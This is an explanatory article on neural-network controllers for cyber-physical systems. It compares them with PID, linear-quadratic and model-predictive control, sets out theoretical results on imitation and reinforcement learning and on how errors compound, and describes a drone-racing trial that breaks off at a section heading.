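# Neural-network controllers in cyber-physical systems: their advantages and their cost in predictability

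## What a neural-network controller is and what it means to predict one

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that software controls through sensors and actuators, such as a car, a drone, a power converter or the cooling system of a large building. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) defines these systems by their dynamics, meaning how the quantities describing the physical part change over time under the influence of digital modules. Engineers call the physical part the plant, and the rule that turns sensor readings into commands the controller, or policy. Traditionally, a specialist designed this rule by hand. A neural-network controller replaces some or all of it with a neural network, which is a mathematical function that chains layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, with weights learned from training data.

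Research on machine learning in cyber-physical systems has moved faster than its use in industry. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, call industrial use "still largely aspirational" and observe that most of the systems in service depend on heavy human monitoring.

### The closed loop

Most drivers have used a control loop in the form of cruise control. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) describe a controller that measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold that speed constant as the slope of the road changes. The handbook chapter *fuzzy control* also lists headwind and the number of passengers as disturbances. The controller has no sensor for the hill, so it responds to the change in speed. When a hill slows the car, the controller opens the throttle, the car speeds up, and the next speed reading includes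 the effect of that command. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller and the plant, here the car, act on each other.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on joining machine learning to control theory, write the loop in time steps numbered k. Leaving aside the set speed, which the controller also receives, it reads:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)
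yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)
uₖ = π(yₖ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| x | state: what one must know about the plant to work out what comes next | the car's speed |
| u | command | throttle position |
| w | disturbance | slope, headwind |
| y, v | measurement and its error | speed reading and its inaccuracy |
| f, h | how the plant moves, how the sensor reads it | engine, mass and drag; speed sensor |
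| π | controller | the rule from reading to throttle |

The designer chooses only π, but the car's motion depends on both π and f. To illustrate with invented numbers, let e be the gap between the set speed and the actual speed, and let each step last one second. With the throttle fixed, a slower car meets less drag, so suppose the gap shrinks by 1% a second. A gentle climb adds 0.1 m/s to it every second. The gap then grows until the two effects balance, when the car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) too slow. A controller that opens the throttle in proportion to the gap could reduce it by a further 19% per second. The rule becomes eₖ₊₁ = 0.8eₖ + 0.1, and the gap settles at 0.5 m/s. If the engine is half as strong as the designer believed, the gap settles at about 0.95 m/s, which is worse but tolerable.

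Atanasov's *Feedback Control Principles* lists both effects among the advantages of feedback, which reduces the influence of disturbances and the sensitivity to wrong model parameters. Feedback doesn't eliminate either problem, and it can also do harm. If the controller in the example tried to correct more than 199% of the gap each second, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and the speed would swing more and more widely. Judging whether the rule is good therefore requires knowing the car it controls.

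### The conventional route

Murray and Åström begin with equations for the car and then turn to the controller. The program files of Caltech's *Cruise control* follow the same order: parameters of the car, an operating condition, a linearised model, and then the controller designs. The engineer has to find the car's mass, its drag and the pull of its engine, and choose the speed around which it will mostly run. The engineer then linearises the model by replacing the true, curved relation between throttle and acceleration with its tangent at that speed, and has to accept that the tangent is accurate only near that speed.

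From there three families of controller cover much of ordinary practice.

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller computes its command from the error alone. It adds three terms, based on the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change, and the engineer sets a gain for each. In the example, the accumulated term would remove the remaining error of half a metre per second, because it keeps growing until the error is zero.

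A linear-quadratic controller starts from a linear model, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, and minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands over time. The engineer supplies A and B and decides how heavily to weigh accuracy against effort. A standard calculation then gives the best rule, u = −Kx. This rule needs the whole state x, so any part of it that the sensors do not measure must be estimated.

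Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step. It uses an explicit model of the controlled system to find the best short sequence of commands, carries out the first, and starts again from the next measurement. The optimisation directly includes limits such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance. MPC needs a model good enough to predict several steps ahead and a computer fast enough to finish before the next command is due. Chemical plants and refineries, which have long used MPC, change slowly enough for the computer to finish in time, but a fast robot may not.

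This work often lets the engineer predict how the system will behave. In the cruise-control example, the gap after k seconds is 0.5 + 0.8ᵏ(e₀ − 0.5) for any initial gap e₀, as long as the model holds. On a steep hill the throttle reaches its limit and can no longer respond in proportion to the gap, so the formula fails. If the controller has an integral term, the accumulated error keeps growing while the throttle is at its limit, which is why Caltech's files include a compensation for this "windup".

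Schoellig and colleagues write that the dynamics model behind a design is "rarely exact". *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) makes the same point about conventional control in general, which is highly predictable in situations the model covers but can fail in situations nobody modelled. To be fair, a neural-network controller should therefore be compared with a conventional controller that is predictable only where its model is right.

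### How a network comes to be the controller

A network can play a small part in this scheme. Schoellig and colleagues describe models of the plant that add a learned correction to equations from physics. An MPC then plans with the improved model, and the commands still come from an optimisation that an engineer can inspect. A network that issues the commands itself is harder to predict. It learns its weights by copying a human or another controller, or by trial and error.

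Copying a human is the oldest of these methods in driving. The developer records pairs of situation and human command, then adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the human's. This is called behaviour cloning and is the simplest form of imitation learning. ALVINN, a road-following vehicle of 1989, took as input a camera picture of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reports that the network also had one feedback unit for the brightness of the road, 29 units in the middle layer and 46 output units that together encoded how sharply to turn. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network had about 36,600 weights, compared with the three gains of a PID controller. Current robot models trained partly by imitation have billions of weights.

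In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat PilotNet as the modern successor. This network learned from human drivers to map camera images to steering, and it controlled a car on real roads. They also describe two problems with the method. The first is that the same picture at a junction can call for left, right or straight on, so later systems also take the navigation instruction as input. The second is drift. If the network steers slightly wide, the car enters a position that a competent human seldom occupied while recording, so the training data hold few examples of how to get back, and the next error is likely to be larger. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, caused here by the controller's own mistakes. One remedy, used in the ChauffeurNet system, is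 to add artificially disturbed situations to the training data so that they include examples of recovery.

The expert can also be an MPC. If it gives good commands but computes them too slowly, engineers can run it offline on many states, store its outputs and train a network to reproduce them. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) traces the idea to Ortega and Camacho, who in 1996 used it on a real robot whose MPC could not otherwise have run in real time. The approach then attracted little attention for almost two decades, until interest returned around 2018. According to Schoellig and colleagues, it has still been run on hardware in only a few cases, including power electronics, robots and a production-grade automotive control unit.

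This kind of copying helps with prediction, because the network can be compared with the original at any state. Suppose the network and the MPC differ by at most ε at the sampled states, every state of interest lies within δ of a sample, and the two commands change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. Then the commands differ by at most ε + (L₁ + L₂)δ at every state of interest. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) uses such a limit on the network's rate of change to design training data that keep the error within a chosen bound. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the adjusted training made the closed-loop behaviour more like that of the original MPC. But a pendulum has very few state variables, and the number of samples needed to keep δ small rises steeply with each additional one.

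Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need an expert. The engineer defines a numerical reward r, and the training procedure searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ), where γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. At each step the network chooses a push to the left, a push to the right or no push. The reward is a product of scores for an upright pole, a centred cart and slow rotation. The algorithm occasionally replaces the network's choice with a random push, because it can discover better actions only by trying them. Performance during training is erratic and sometimes gets worse. The procedure does not require the engineer to model how the pole swings.

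This training takes many trials, so robotics developers commonly train the controller in a simulator and then transfer it to the machine, though some train directly on the hardware. Simulators never match reality exactly. The usual precaution is domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics or appearance (such as masses, friction or lighting) during training so that the controller tolerates the differences. Schoellig and colleagues caution that this compensates for only part of the mismatch and reduces performance by an amount that is hard to predict. Another variant, offline RL, learns from a fixed set of past interactions without new trials. Distribution shift is a central problem in offline RL because the trained policy may choose actions that the data barely cover.

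### Where networks sit in a car

In a car, π is usually a chain of functions, and a network may fill one link or all of them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out the classical sequence. A failure means something different at each stage:

- Perception detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable surface and estimates where others are and how fast they move. Errors here have a plain meaning. A pedestrian was there and the network missed her, and testers can count such cases against labelled images.
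- Prediction forecasts the paths of others over several seconds. If the network gave a cyclist one chance in ten of turning left and he turns left, that alone does not make the forecast wrong. Only a large number of forecasts, set against what followed, can do so.
- Planning chooses the car's own path. Several paths may be equally good, so a departure from what a human did is no fault in itself, whereas a collision or a breach of the traffic rules is.
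- Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. The error is the distance between the planned path and the driven one, and the methods of the conventional route apply directly.

Errors pass down this chain. In Kapse's example, perception misreads a traffic light, and the planner plans correctly from that wrong fact and sends the car into a crossing. Information is also lost when a detector passes on only a box and a label and discards the surrounding scene. Guan and colleagues add that developers tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. The rate of missed pedestrians therefore differs from the crash rate, since the car may have braked for another reason after a miss, or a correct detection may have come too late.

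End-to-end driving is a response to these interfaces. One network, or a chain trained jointly, maps sensor data to a planned path or to steering and pedal commands. The term once meant a single step from camera to steering wheel, but Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems keep maps, object lists and predicted motion as intermediate stages and train all the stages to improve the final plan. This leaves mainly the driving itself to judge. When the driving goes wrong, as Kapse notes, the source of the error is often hard to find, whereas in a modular system an engineer can usually trace it to one component.

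### What engineers expect to gain

Neural networks can help control plants that are hard to model. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) lists racing cars, snake robots and dexterous robot hands among the systems that had long been very hard to control, and adds that networks can take in camera images directly. No one has written an equation that maps pixels to a steering angle. Some tasks are also hard to specify at all. A developer can record a thousand considerate lane changes more easily than define one. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that networks can replace computation-heavy policies such as MPC, while adapting better to uncertainty and being less conservative. Schoellig and colleagues also mention that networks have a constant running time, which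 matters when a command is due every millisecond.

These are reasons to try a network, not measurements from real machines, and some of them need qualifying. The speed advantage is over MPC; a PID controller needs only a handful of multiplications, so no network will be faster. A policy trained by RL in a simulator contains no hand-made model, but the simulator usually does, and a network that copies an MPC also copies the effects of any errors in the MPC's model. Conventional controllers don't always need a hand-made model either. In a pole-balancing example, Schoellig and colleagues use a search method called Bayesian optimisation to tune a single gain of a fixed controller directly from 30-second trials, and come close to the best value after five iterations. The advantages claimed for images and for tasks that can't be specified seem the hardest to match by conventional means, because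 the engineer has nothing to linearise.

### Three questions about predictability

A trained network is normally a fixed function, so it returns the same command whenever it gets the same reading. Some reinforcement-learning policies sample their actions at random, but this is a design choice. Engineers who call a neural-network controller unpredictable mean that they cannot say in advance how it will respond to untested readings, or what state the control loop will be in after thousands of steps. This complaint combines three separate questions.

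Control theory uses forward invariance to bound a closed loop's behaviour for every state in a given set. A set S of states is forward invariant if every run that starts in S stays in S from then on. A state that breaks no limit can still lead to one being broken. A car at 100 km/h, ten metres from a wall, has hit nothing yet, but with brakes that decelerate it at 8 m/s² it needs about 48 metres to stop. The safe set consists of the states in which the distance in metres is at least v²/16, where v is the speed in m/s, and the controller has to keep the car inside it. Since S contains infinitely many states, test driving cannot show that S is forward invariant. That requires an argument covering every state, which a network does not come with. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) examines network controllers on a simple benchmark and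 proves that the closed loop has many persistent solutions and periodic orbits (motions that repeat the same cycle for ever), which tests can overlook.

Predicting a controller can also mean knowing its failure rate. A rate is an average over the situations that occur, so it depends on their mix as much as on the controller. Training minimises an average error over sampled inputs and, as Scaramuzza and Tamburri remark, offers no guarantee on the inputs that turn up in operation. Even RL methods with an explicit safety requirement often state it as an expectation, E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d, where c measures violations and d is the permitted total. A controller can meet that limit and still fail every time in one rare situation. The rate and a bound can each be known without the other. An operator may learn the rate from long service without being able to bound anything, while a proof about a model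 does not establish how often the road differs from the model.

Neither answer is guaranteed to hold when conditions change. A bound holds for a particular f and a particular range of disturbances w, and a rate holds for a particular mix of situations. Worn tyres change f, and a move to another city changes the mix. Conventional controllers face the same difficulty, as the steep hill showed, but their design documents usually state the assumptions, such as the car's mass, the range of slopes, and the speed around which the tangent is a good approximation. If the car tows a trailer, an engineer can put in the new mass and calculate again. Domain randomization at least provides a written range for each quantity that the developer thought of varying. Recordings of human driving come with no such list, so someone can search them for snow only after thinking that snow might matter.

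## What mathematical theory promises and leaves open

Mathematical theory has firm results on whether a neural network can represent a good control law. Its results on whether training will find that network and how the closed loop will then behave are weaker and depend on assumptions about the plant and the data.

### Universal approximation

A network with a single middle layer of N units computes

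π_N(x) = Σ cᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N,

where σ is a fixed non-linear function and training adjusts the weights w, b and c. The universal approximation theorem concerns how closely such a sum can follow another function. Take any continuous control law π*, any closed and bounded region D of states, and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for some N there are weights that make |π_N(x) − π*(x)| ≤ ε at every x in D. The functions that engineers commonly use for σ meet this condition.

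A wide enough neural network can come close to any continuous control law, whereas three PID gains can represent only a narrow family of laws. An engineer can therefore choose a network as the controller before knowing what shape a good law has. Narendra and Parthasarathy made the early case for using this flexibility in control in 1990, with simulations in which networks both modelled non-linear plants and controlled them.

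A small ε can also limit how far the closed loop departs from its behavior under π*. Suppose that under π* the distance between any two runs shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step, and that an error of ε in the command shifts the next state by at most ε. The gap d between a run under the network and a run under π* then satisfies dₖ₊₁ ≤ ρdₖ + ε. If both runs start at the same state, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the network's run stays within 0.1 of the run under π*. This bound holds only if the error is at most ε at every state the network's run enters and the run never leaves D.

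Training does not guarantee that, because it lowers only an average error. The theorem gives no method for finding the weights and, in this basic form, does not specify how large N must be. It also does not restrict the output outside D, so two networks that agree closely inside D may give opposite commands just beyond its edge. Finally, the theorem requires the control law to be continuous. A rule for passing an obstacle on the left or on the right jumps from one command to the other, and a continuous network that approximates the jump must somewhere output the commands in between, including straight ahead.

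### Learning from reward without an equation of the plant

Reinforcement learning starts without a good law to approximate. Let πθ(u | x) be the probability that a policy with weights θ picks command u in state x, let τ be a complete run, and let R(τ) be its total reward. Training should raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. The probability of a run is a product:

P(τ) = p(x₀) · Πₖ πθ(uₖ | xₖ) · p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, uₖ)

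The plant enters through the last factor, which gives the chance of each next state. To find out how J changes with θ, one can use the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, which gives ∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the plant's response do not depend on θ once the state and command are given, so their terms have zero gradient and drop out. What remains is the policy gradient:

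∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₖ ∇log πθ(uₖ | xₖ) ]

The bracketed quantity depends only on the network and the record of a run, so an engineer can run the current policy many times, average that quantity, and move θ a little in the direction of the average.

In a one-step example of the formula, a policy pushes a cart left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise right, and only a left push earns a reward, of 1. At θ = 0 both pushes are equally likely, and the gradient of log π is 0.5 for a left push and −0.5 for a right push. Averaging reward times gradient requires no information about why left pushes succeed, and gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Differentiating J = p directly gives p(1 − p), which is also 0.25.

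It does need many runs. R(τ) combines the effects of all the commands in a run, so a single run gives a noisy estimate, and the basic method needs fresh runs from the new policy after each change of θ. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by also training an estimate of how much reward to expect. Schoellig and colleagues nevertheless describe these methods as extremely data hungry. As a hypothetical example, a million 30-second runs would occupy one machine for 347 days.

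Developers therefore usually run the trials in a simulator, which reintroduces a model of the plant. The formula requires only that the simulator produce a next state, so the simulator can include collisions and changing contacts that are awkward to handle in a conventional design. The trained policy still depends on the simulated masses and friction, much as an MPC depends on its model, and developers may have to retrain the network if a mass changes.

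Some developers have the computer learn the model from data as well. Schoellig and colleagues point out that traditional control uses models to prove properties such as stability, whereas model-based reinforcement learning uses them mainly to learn from fewer trials.

### Average reward and the worst runs

J is an average, and very different controllers can have nearly the same average. Suppose controller A scores 100 in 9,999 of 10,000 runs and crashes in the other, scoring 0, while controller B scores 99.9 every time. Their averages are 99.99 and 99.9, so training on expected reward favors A.

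The engineer can respond by penalising crashes. In this example, B scores higher on average once a crash scores below −900. But a penalty affects training only if crashes occur during training, and there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs of controller A include no crash. The discount factor γ can weaken the penalty further. With γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its full penalty.

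A high average score limits the share of runs that can fail. If the score of every run lies between 0 and 1 and the mean is 1 − δ, then the share of runs scoring 1 − t or less is at most δ/t. A mean of 0.999 thus allows up to one run in a thousand to score zero, but we cannot tell from the mean which runs those are.

Schoellig and colleagues set out in a table what several families of methods require and which closed-loop guarantees they can offer. For reinforcement learning without a model, the entry under guarantees is "none intrinsic". A selection of the rows, slightly simplified, shows how it compares:

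| Method | What the engineer supplies | Closed-loop guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to data | linear structure or a chosen set of basis functions | robust stability; limits kept robustly or with a stated probability |
| Neural network as a model of the plant | network design, optionally physical structure | stability, by bounding how sharply the network responds |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | reward, definition of states and commands | none intrinsic |
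| Model-based reinforcement learning | the same, optionally structure in the model | safety through added certificates, safety filters or soft constraints |
| Imitation, including copies of an MPC | an expert | limits kept despite copying errors, through safety margins or correction of commands |
| Automatic tuning of a fixed controller | the controller's structure | those of the structure |

The entries do not cover every variant, but methods that offer stronger guarantees generally require the engineer to supply more structure. "None intrinsic" means that training does not establish whether the resulting policy is stable, so any guarantee has to come from a later proof or an added component. For imitation, a safety margin protects the loop only if the engineer knows how large the copying errors can become.

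### How copying errors build up

Suppose a network copies an expert for T steps. In the situations that the expert visits, it picks the wrong command with average probability ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1. As long as the network has made no mistake, it is still in the expert's situations, so the chance that a run contains a mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake the network may be somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

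Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 1 in 10,000, independent mistakes would give an average cost of 0.01. The bound, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, allows a cost of 1, or 4 for a run twice as long. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) confirms that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

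Mistakes do less harm where an expert could recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, provided that ε is the network's error rate in the situations it brings about itself. They do this by transferring control from the expert to the network one step at a time. Each of the T transfers adds at most u if the two commands differ and nothing if they agree. On a wide, empty road, u may be the cost of only a few steps. Beside a cliff, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the run, so u is close to T and the bound is no better than before.

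DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lowers the network's error rate in the situations it encounters while controlling the machine. The developer trains a first network on the expert's recordings and lets it control the machine. The expert then supplies the right command for each situation that came up. The developer adds these situations and commands to all the earlier data, trains again, and repeats the cycle. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies meets the bound uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all rounds.

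Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a controller had to reproduce it from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more of the person's laps alone did not reduce the number of falls, since the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and it stopped falling after 15 rounds. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on the program's play often got stuck against obstacles, a position absent from the recordings, but the DAgger controllers learned to get free.

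These experiments used linear controllers, and the guarantee assumes that the training error is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's training error is generally not strongly convex in its weights. Training also requires letting an unfinished controller run the machine, which is harmless in a game but can be dangerous on a motorway, and the expert must judge situations without feeling how the machine responds to her own commands.

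### Commands that vary continuously

The T² bound counts every command as right or wrong. That suits a game with buttons, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and if the driver steered 2 degrees, a network output of 2.01 degrees counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this makes the bound useless. From n exact samples, one can learn a function of limited slope to within about 1/n and still miss its exact value practically everywhere. The error rate ε is then 1, and the bound becomes T², which is more than the largest possible total loss over T steps.

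Even when errors are measured by their size, a small average error doesn't guarantee good control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of seemingly easy tasks in which the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and both the plant and the expert's control law are smooth. A learning method can copy the expert with an average error εₙ that shrinks as the number n of demonstrations grows. Yet for every method that returns a policy of a simple kind, there is at least one task in the family where the expected extra cost over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ εₙ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

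The core of the argument fits into two small linear plants. The numbers below follow from one choice of the free parameter in their construction. Each plant has two quantities, p and q, and two commands, u₁ and u₂:

Plant A: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁, q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂
Plant B: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁, q′ = 0.2q + u₂

With both commands at zero, either plant returns to rest. In A, p would grow on its own, but its coupling with q holds it back. In these demonstrations p is always zero and the expert applies u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0, so recordings from A and B are identical. A network that copies them has to apply −0.6q, which removes the effect of q on p. Training must also produce some response to p, say u₁ = ap − 0.6q. Near rest, p is then multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in A and by −0.9 + a in B. An error in p dies out in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between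 −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets errors grow by 15% per step in either plant. The initial error in p comes from another part of the full construction, which is non-linear and which the network can learn only approximately.

The theorem describes the worst task in a family, so it does not imply that every copied controller will diverge. It assumes that the developer doesn't know the plant's equations and learns the policy only from the recordings, without trying anything out or asking the expert again. It also assumes that the policy responds smoothly, uses only the current state, and adds the same randomness everywhere, if any. Knowing the equations would help because the developer could then consider only policies that stabilise the plant. If the plant may be unstable by itself, Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth of 2ᴴ, again up to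 a ceiling, without these restrictions on the policy. This result holds for every method that learns from expert recordings alone, provided that the plant has enough state variables.

In their simulations of the hard but stable system, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the learned controllers performed worse when run. A developer who watched only that error would have concluded that the controller was improving. Random commands eventually gave better results than any of the learned controllers, because the system damps disturbances.

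Better data can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert stabilises the plant and the expert's states are spread widely enough in all directions, the performance lost by plain copying grows only in proportion to H. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical way to collect such data, which is to add noise to the expert's commands while the expert is in control, so that the recordings contain small departures and the expert's responses to them. This works even for unstable plants, as long as the expert stabilises them, and it doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly. On a simulated two-legged runner, it performed about as well as more elaborate iterative methods.

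Zhang and colleagues show that action chunking is enough for plants that settle by themselves. In action chunking, the network outputs a sequence of commands, and the machine carries them out without further input from the network. The usual motivation, given in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues use control theory to add that errors cannot pass back through the network during a sequence, so the stable plant has time to damp them. Many robot arms nearly meet this stability condition because a conventional low-level controller holds the arm at the position set by the network.

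*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined how often the stability condition holds in practice. It tracked the effect of small errors from individual states and found that clearly stable states were uncommon. Where a rate of growth or decay could be measured, errors often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training controllers to recover from deviations.

Two further results narrow the gap under stated conditions. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that DAgger-style training reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial for an unstable plasma. Rounding commands to a finite set makes exact agreement with the expert possible again, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that copying the expert then works if the plant is stable and the expert's control law is smooth. Simchowitz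 and colleagues warn that without such conditions, the rounding error itself can compound.

Even so, copying often succeeds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions tasks that controllers trained on human demonstrations solved but competing reinforcement-learning methods did not. It attributes failures mainly to gaps in the data and to training choices. This fits the theory, since most of the remedies add more of the relevant states to the recordings.

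### A perfect copy with a hidden boundary

Even a copy without any error on its training region can fail, and one state variable is enough to show it. Take the plant

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ.

Left alone, the state moves 20% further from zero at each step. The expert applies uₖ = −0.7xₖ, which turns the loop into xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ and halves the state each time. All recordings lie within |x| ≤ 1, and there the network reproduces the expert exactly. Beyond that range its output never exceeds 0.7 in size. Assume the most favourable case, in which the network still pushes towards zero with the full 0.7. For x above 1 the loop is then xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ − 0.7, and two nearby starting points lead to opposite outcomes:

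| Step | Start at 3.4 | Start at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 4.12 |
| 15 | 1.96 | 5.04 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 7.33 |

The run from 3.4 reaches the region of exact copying after 18 steps and then heads quickly to zero. The run from 3.6 never comes back. The boundary between them is the state at which the push just cancels the growth. With a for the plant's growth factor, it satisfies x = ax − 0.7, so it lies at

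x = 0.7/(a − 1),

which is 3.5 for a = 1.2. By symmetry there is another at −3.5.

The plant may change, as a machine does when it carries a heavier load or wears out. If a rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the network's boundary falls from 3.5 to 1.4. The expert's own law works much better after such a change. It multiplies the state by a − 0.7 at each step, which is 0.8 for a = 1.5, and it remains stable until a reaches 1.7. At that value, the network's boundary has fallen to 1, the edge of the recorded region.

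No test that starts within |x| ≤ 1 reveals the boundary, because the two controllers differ only at states that these tests never reach. With a = 1.2, the state halves at every step under both. With a = 1.5, it shrinks by only 20% per step. A tester would notice the slower recovery, but the expert's law recovers just as slowly and has no boundary at 1.4.

A conventional controller with limited output also has such a boundary. If the plant is unstable (a > 1) and the actuator cannot push harder than U, no controller can bring back a state beyond U/(a − 1), because even a full push leaves the next state further out. A proportional controller with a gain of 0.7 and an actuator limited to 0.7 would behave exactly like the network in this example. But its engineer knows a and U, so can recalculate the boundary when the load changes.

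For the network, the relevant limit is the output its weights produce outside the training data, which may be well below what the actuator could deliver. With one input, an engineer can plot that output and read off the limit. The work grows quickly with more state variables, and proving properties of a network is computationally hard in general. Schoellig and colleagues note that methods which compute the safe set on a grid need exponentially more computation as state variables are added. At 100 grid points per variable, one variable needs 100 points and six need a trillion. The same problem arises for conventional controllers of complicated non-linear plants, so their boundaries are also easy to compute only where the model is simple.

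## Trials against conventional controllers on real machines

Engineers cannot tell from theory alone whether training will find a better controller for a particular machine. They can find out by running a neural network and a conventional controller on the same machine and task. The result depends partly on which conventional controller they choose and how carefully they tune it.

### A drone race

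In drone racing, a four-rotor drone flies through gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. It flies close to its limits of thrust and acceleration, so a small error slows it down or makes it crash. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network with two forms of MPC on a seven-gate track designed by a professional pilot.

In trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours before the flight calculating the fastest possible lap, including the drone's position and speed at every moment. During the flight, a model predictive controller (MPC) minimises the squared difference between the drone's actual state and the state planned for that moment. In contouring control, the MPC follows a path through the gates without a fixed schedule, balancing progress along the path against distance from it.

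The network has no path to follow. Song and colleagues trained it by RL with the reward

rₖ = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. The drone earns reward for every metre it gains on the next gate and loses a little for spinning. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10. The network takes in 36 numbers, which describe the drone's velocity and orientation and the corners of the next two gates. It puts out a total thrust and three rotation rates, and a faster conventional controller turns these into motor commands.

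All three designs started from the same nominal model, which treats the drone as a simple rigid body. Song and colleagues tested the controllers on that model, on a more realistic simulation of the propellers' aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation, each controller flew from 50 random starting positions with a 40-millisecond delay. Thrust and drag varied at random even in the nominal tests. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average lap time.

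| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

On the nominal model, the network was the slowest of the three controllers, but it always finished. Trajectory tracking was the fastest because its plan uses all the available thrust all the time. That leaves the drone no spare thrust to catch up if it falls behind. The real drone crashed immediately after launch under trajectory tracking.

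Despite the zeros, a conventional controller can fly the track if it flies more slowly. Song and colleagues cite an earlier team that planned with less than full thrust and achieved 100% success on a real drone at 6.12 seconds a lap. Another team, using a contouring controller that an expert had tuned at the track, averaged 5.8 seconds. The network's 5.35 seconds is about 13% quicker than the lap that always succeeded, but the network failed in 15% of runs. A racing team might well accept that failure rate for the extra speed, but a delivery company would not.

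Song and colleagues don't state how many real flights the 50% and the 85% are based on. The smallest number of flights that gives exactly 85% is 20, with 17 successes. With 20 flights, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 62% to 97%.

They also built a more powerful drone, with a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight, and flew it five times for three laps each. The network completed all 15 laps and reached 108 km/h. One flight used an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. Those laps took longer, but the drone stayed under control.

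In June 2022 the network competed in time trials against three professional pilots, including the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. After ten minutes of training in simulation, the network set the best lap times and varied less from lap to lap. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the network had better information than the pilots, because 36 cameras around the arena measured the drone's position almost perfectly, and that it reacted with less delay. The race is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would fly a drone that has to find the gates with its own camera.

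### Why the network won

The network might have won because RL solves the control problem better, or because it solved a different problem. Song and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with two further experiments in simulation.

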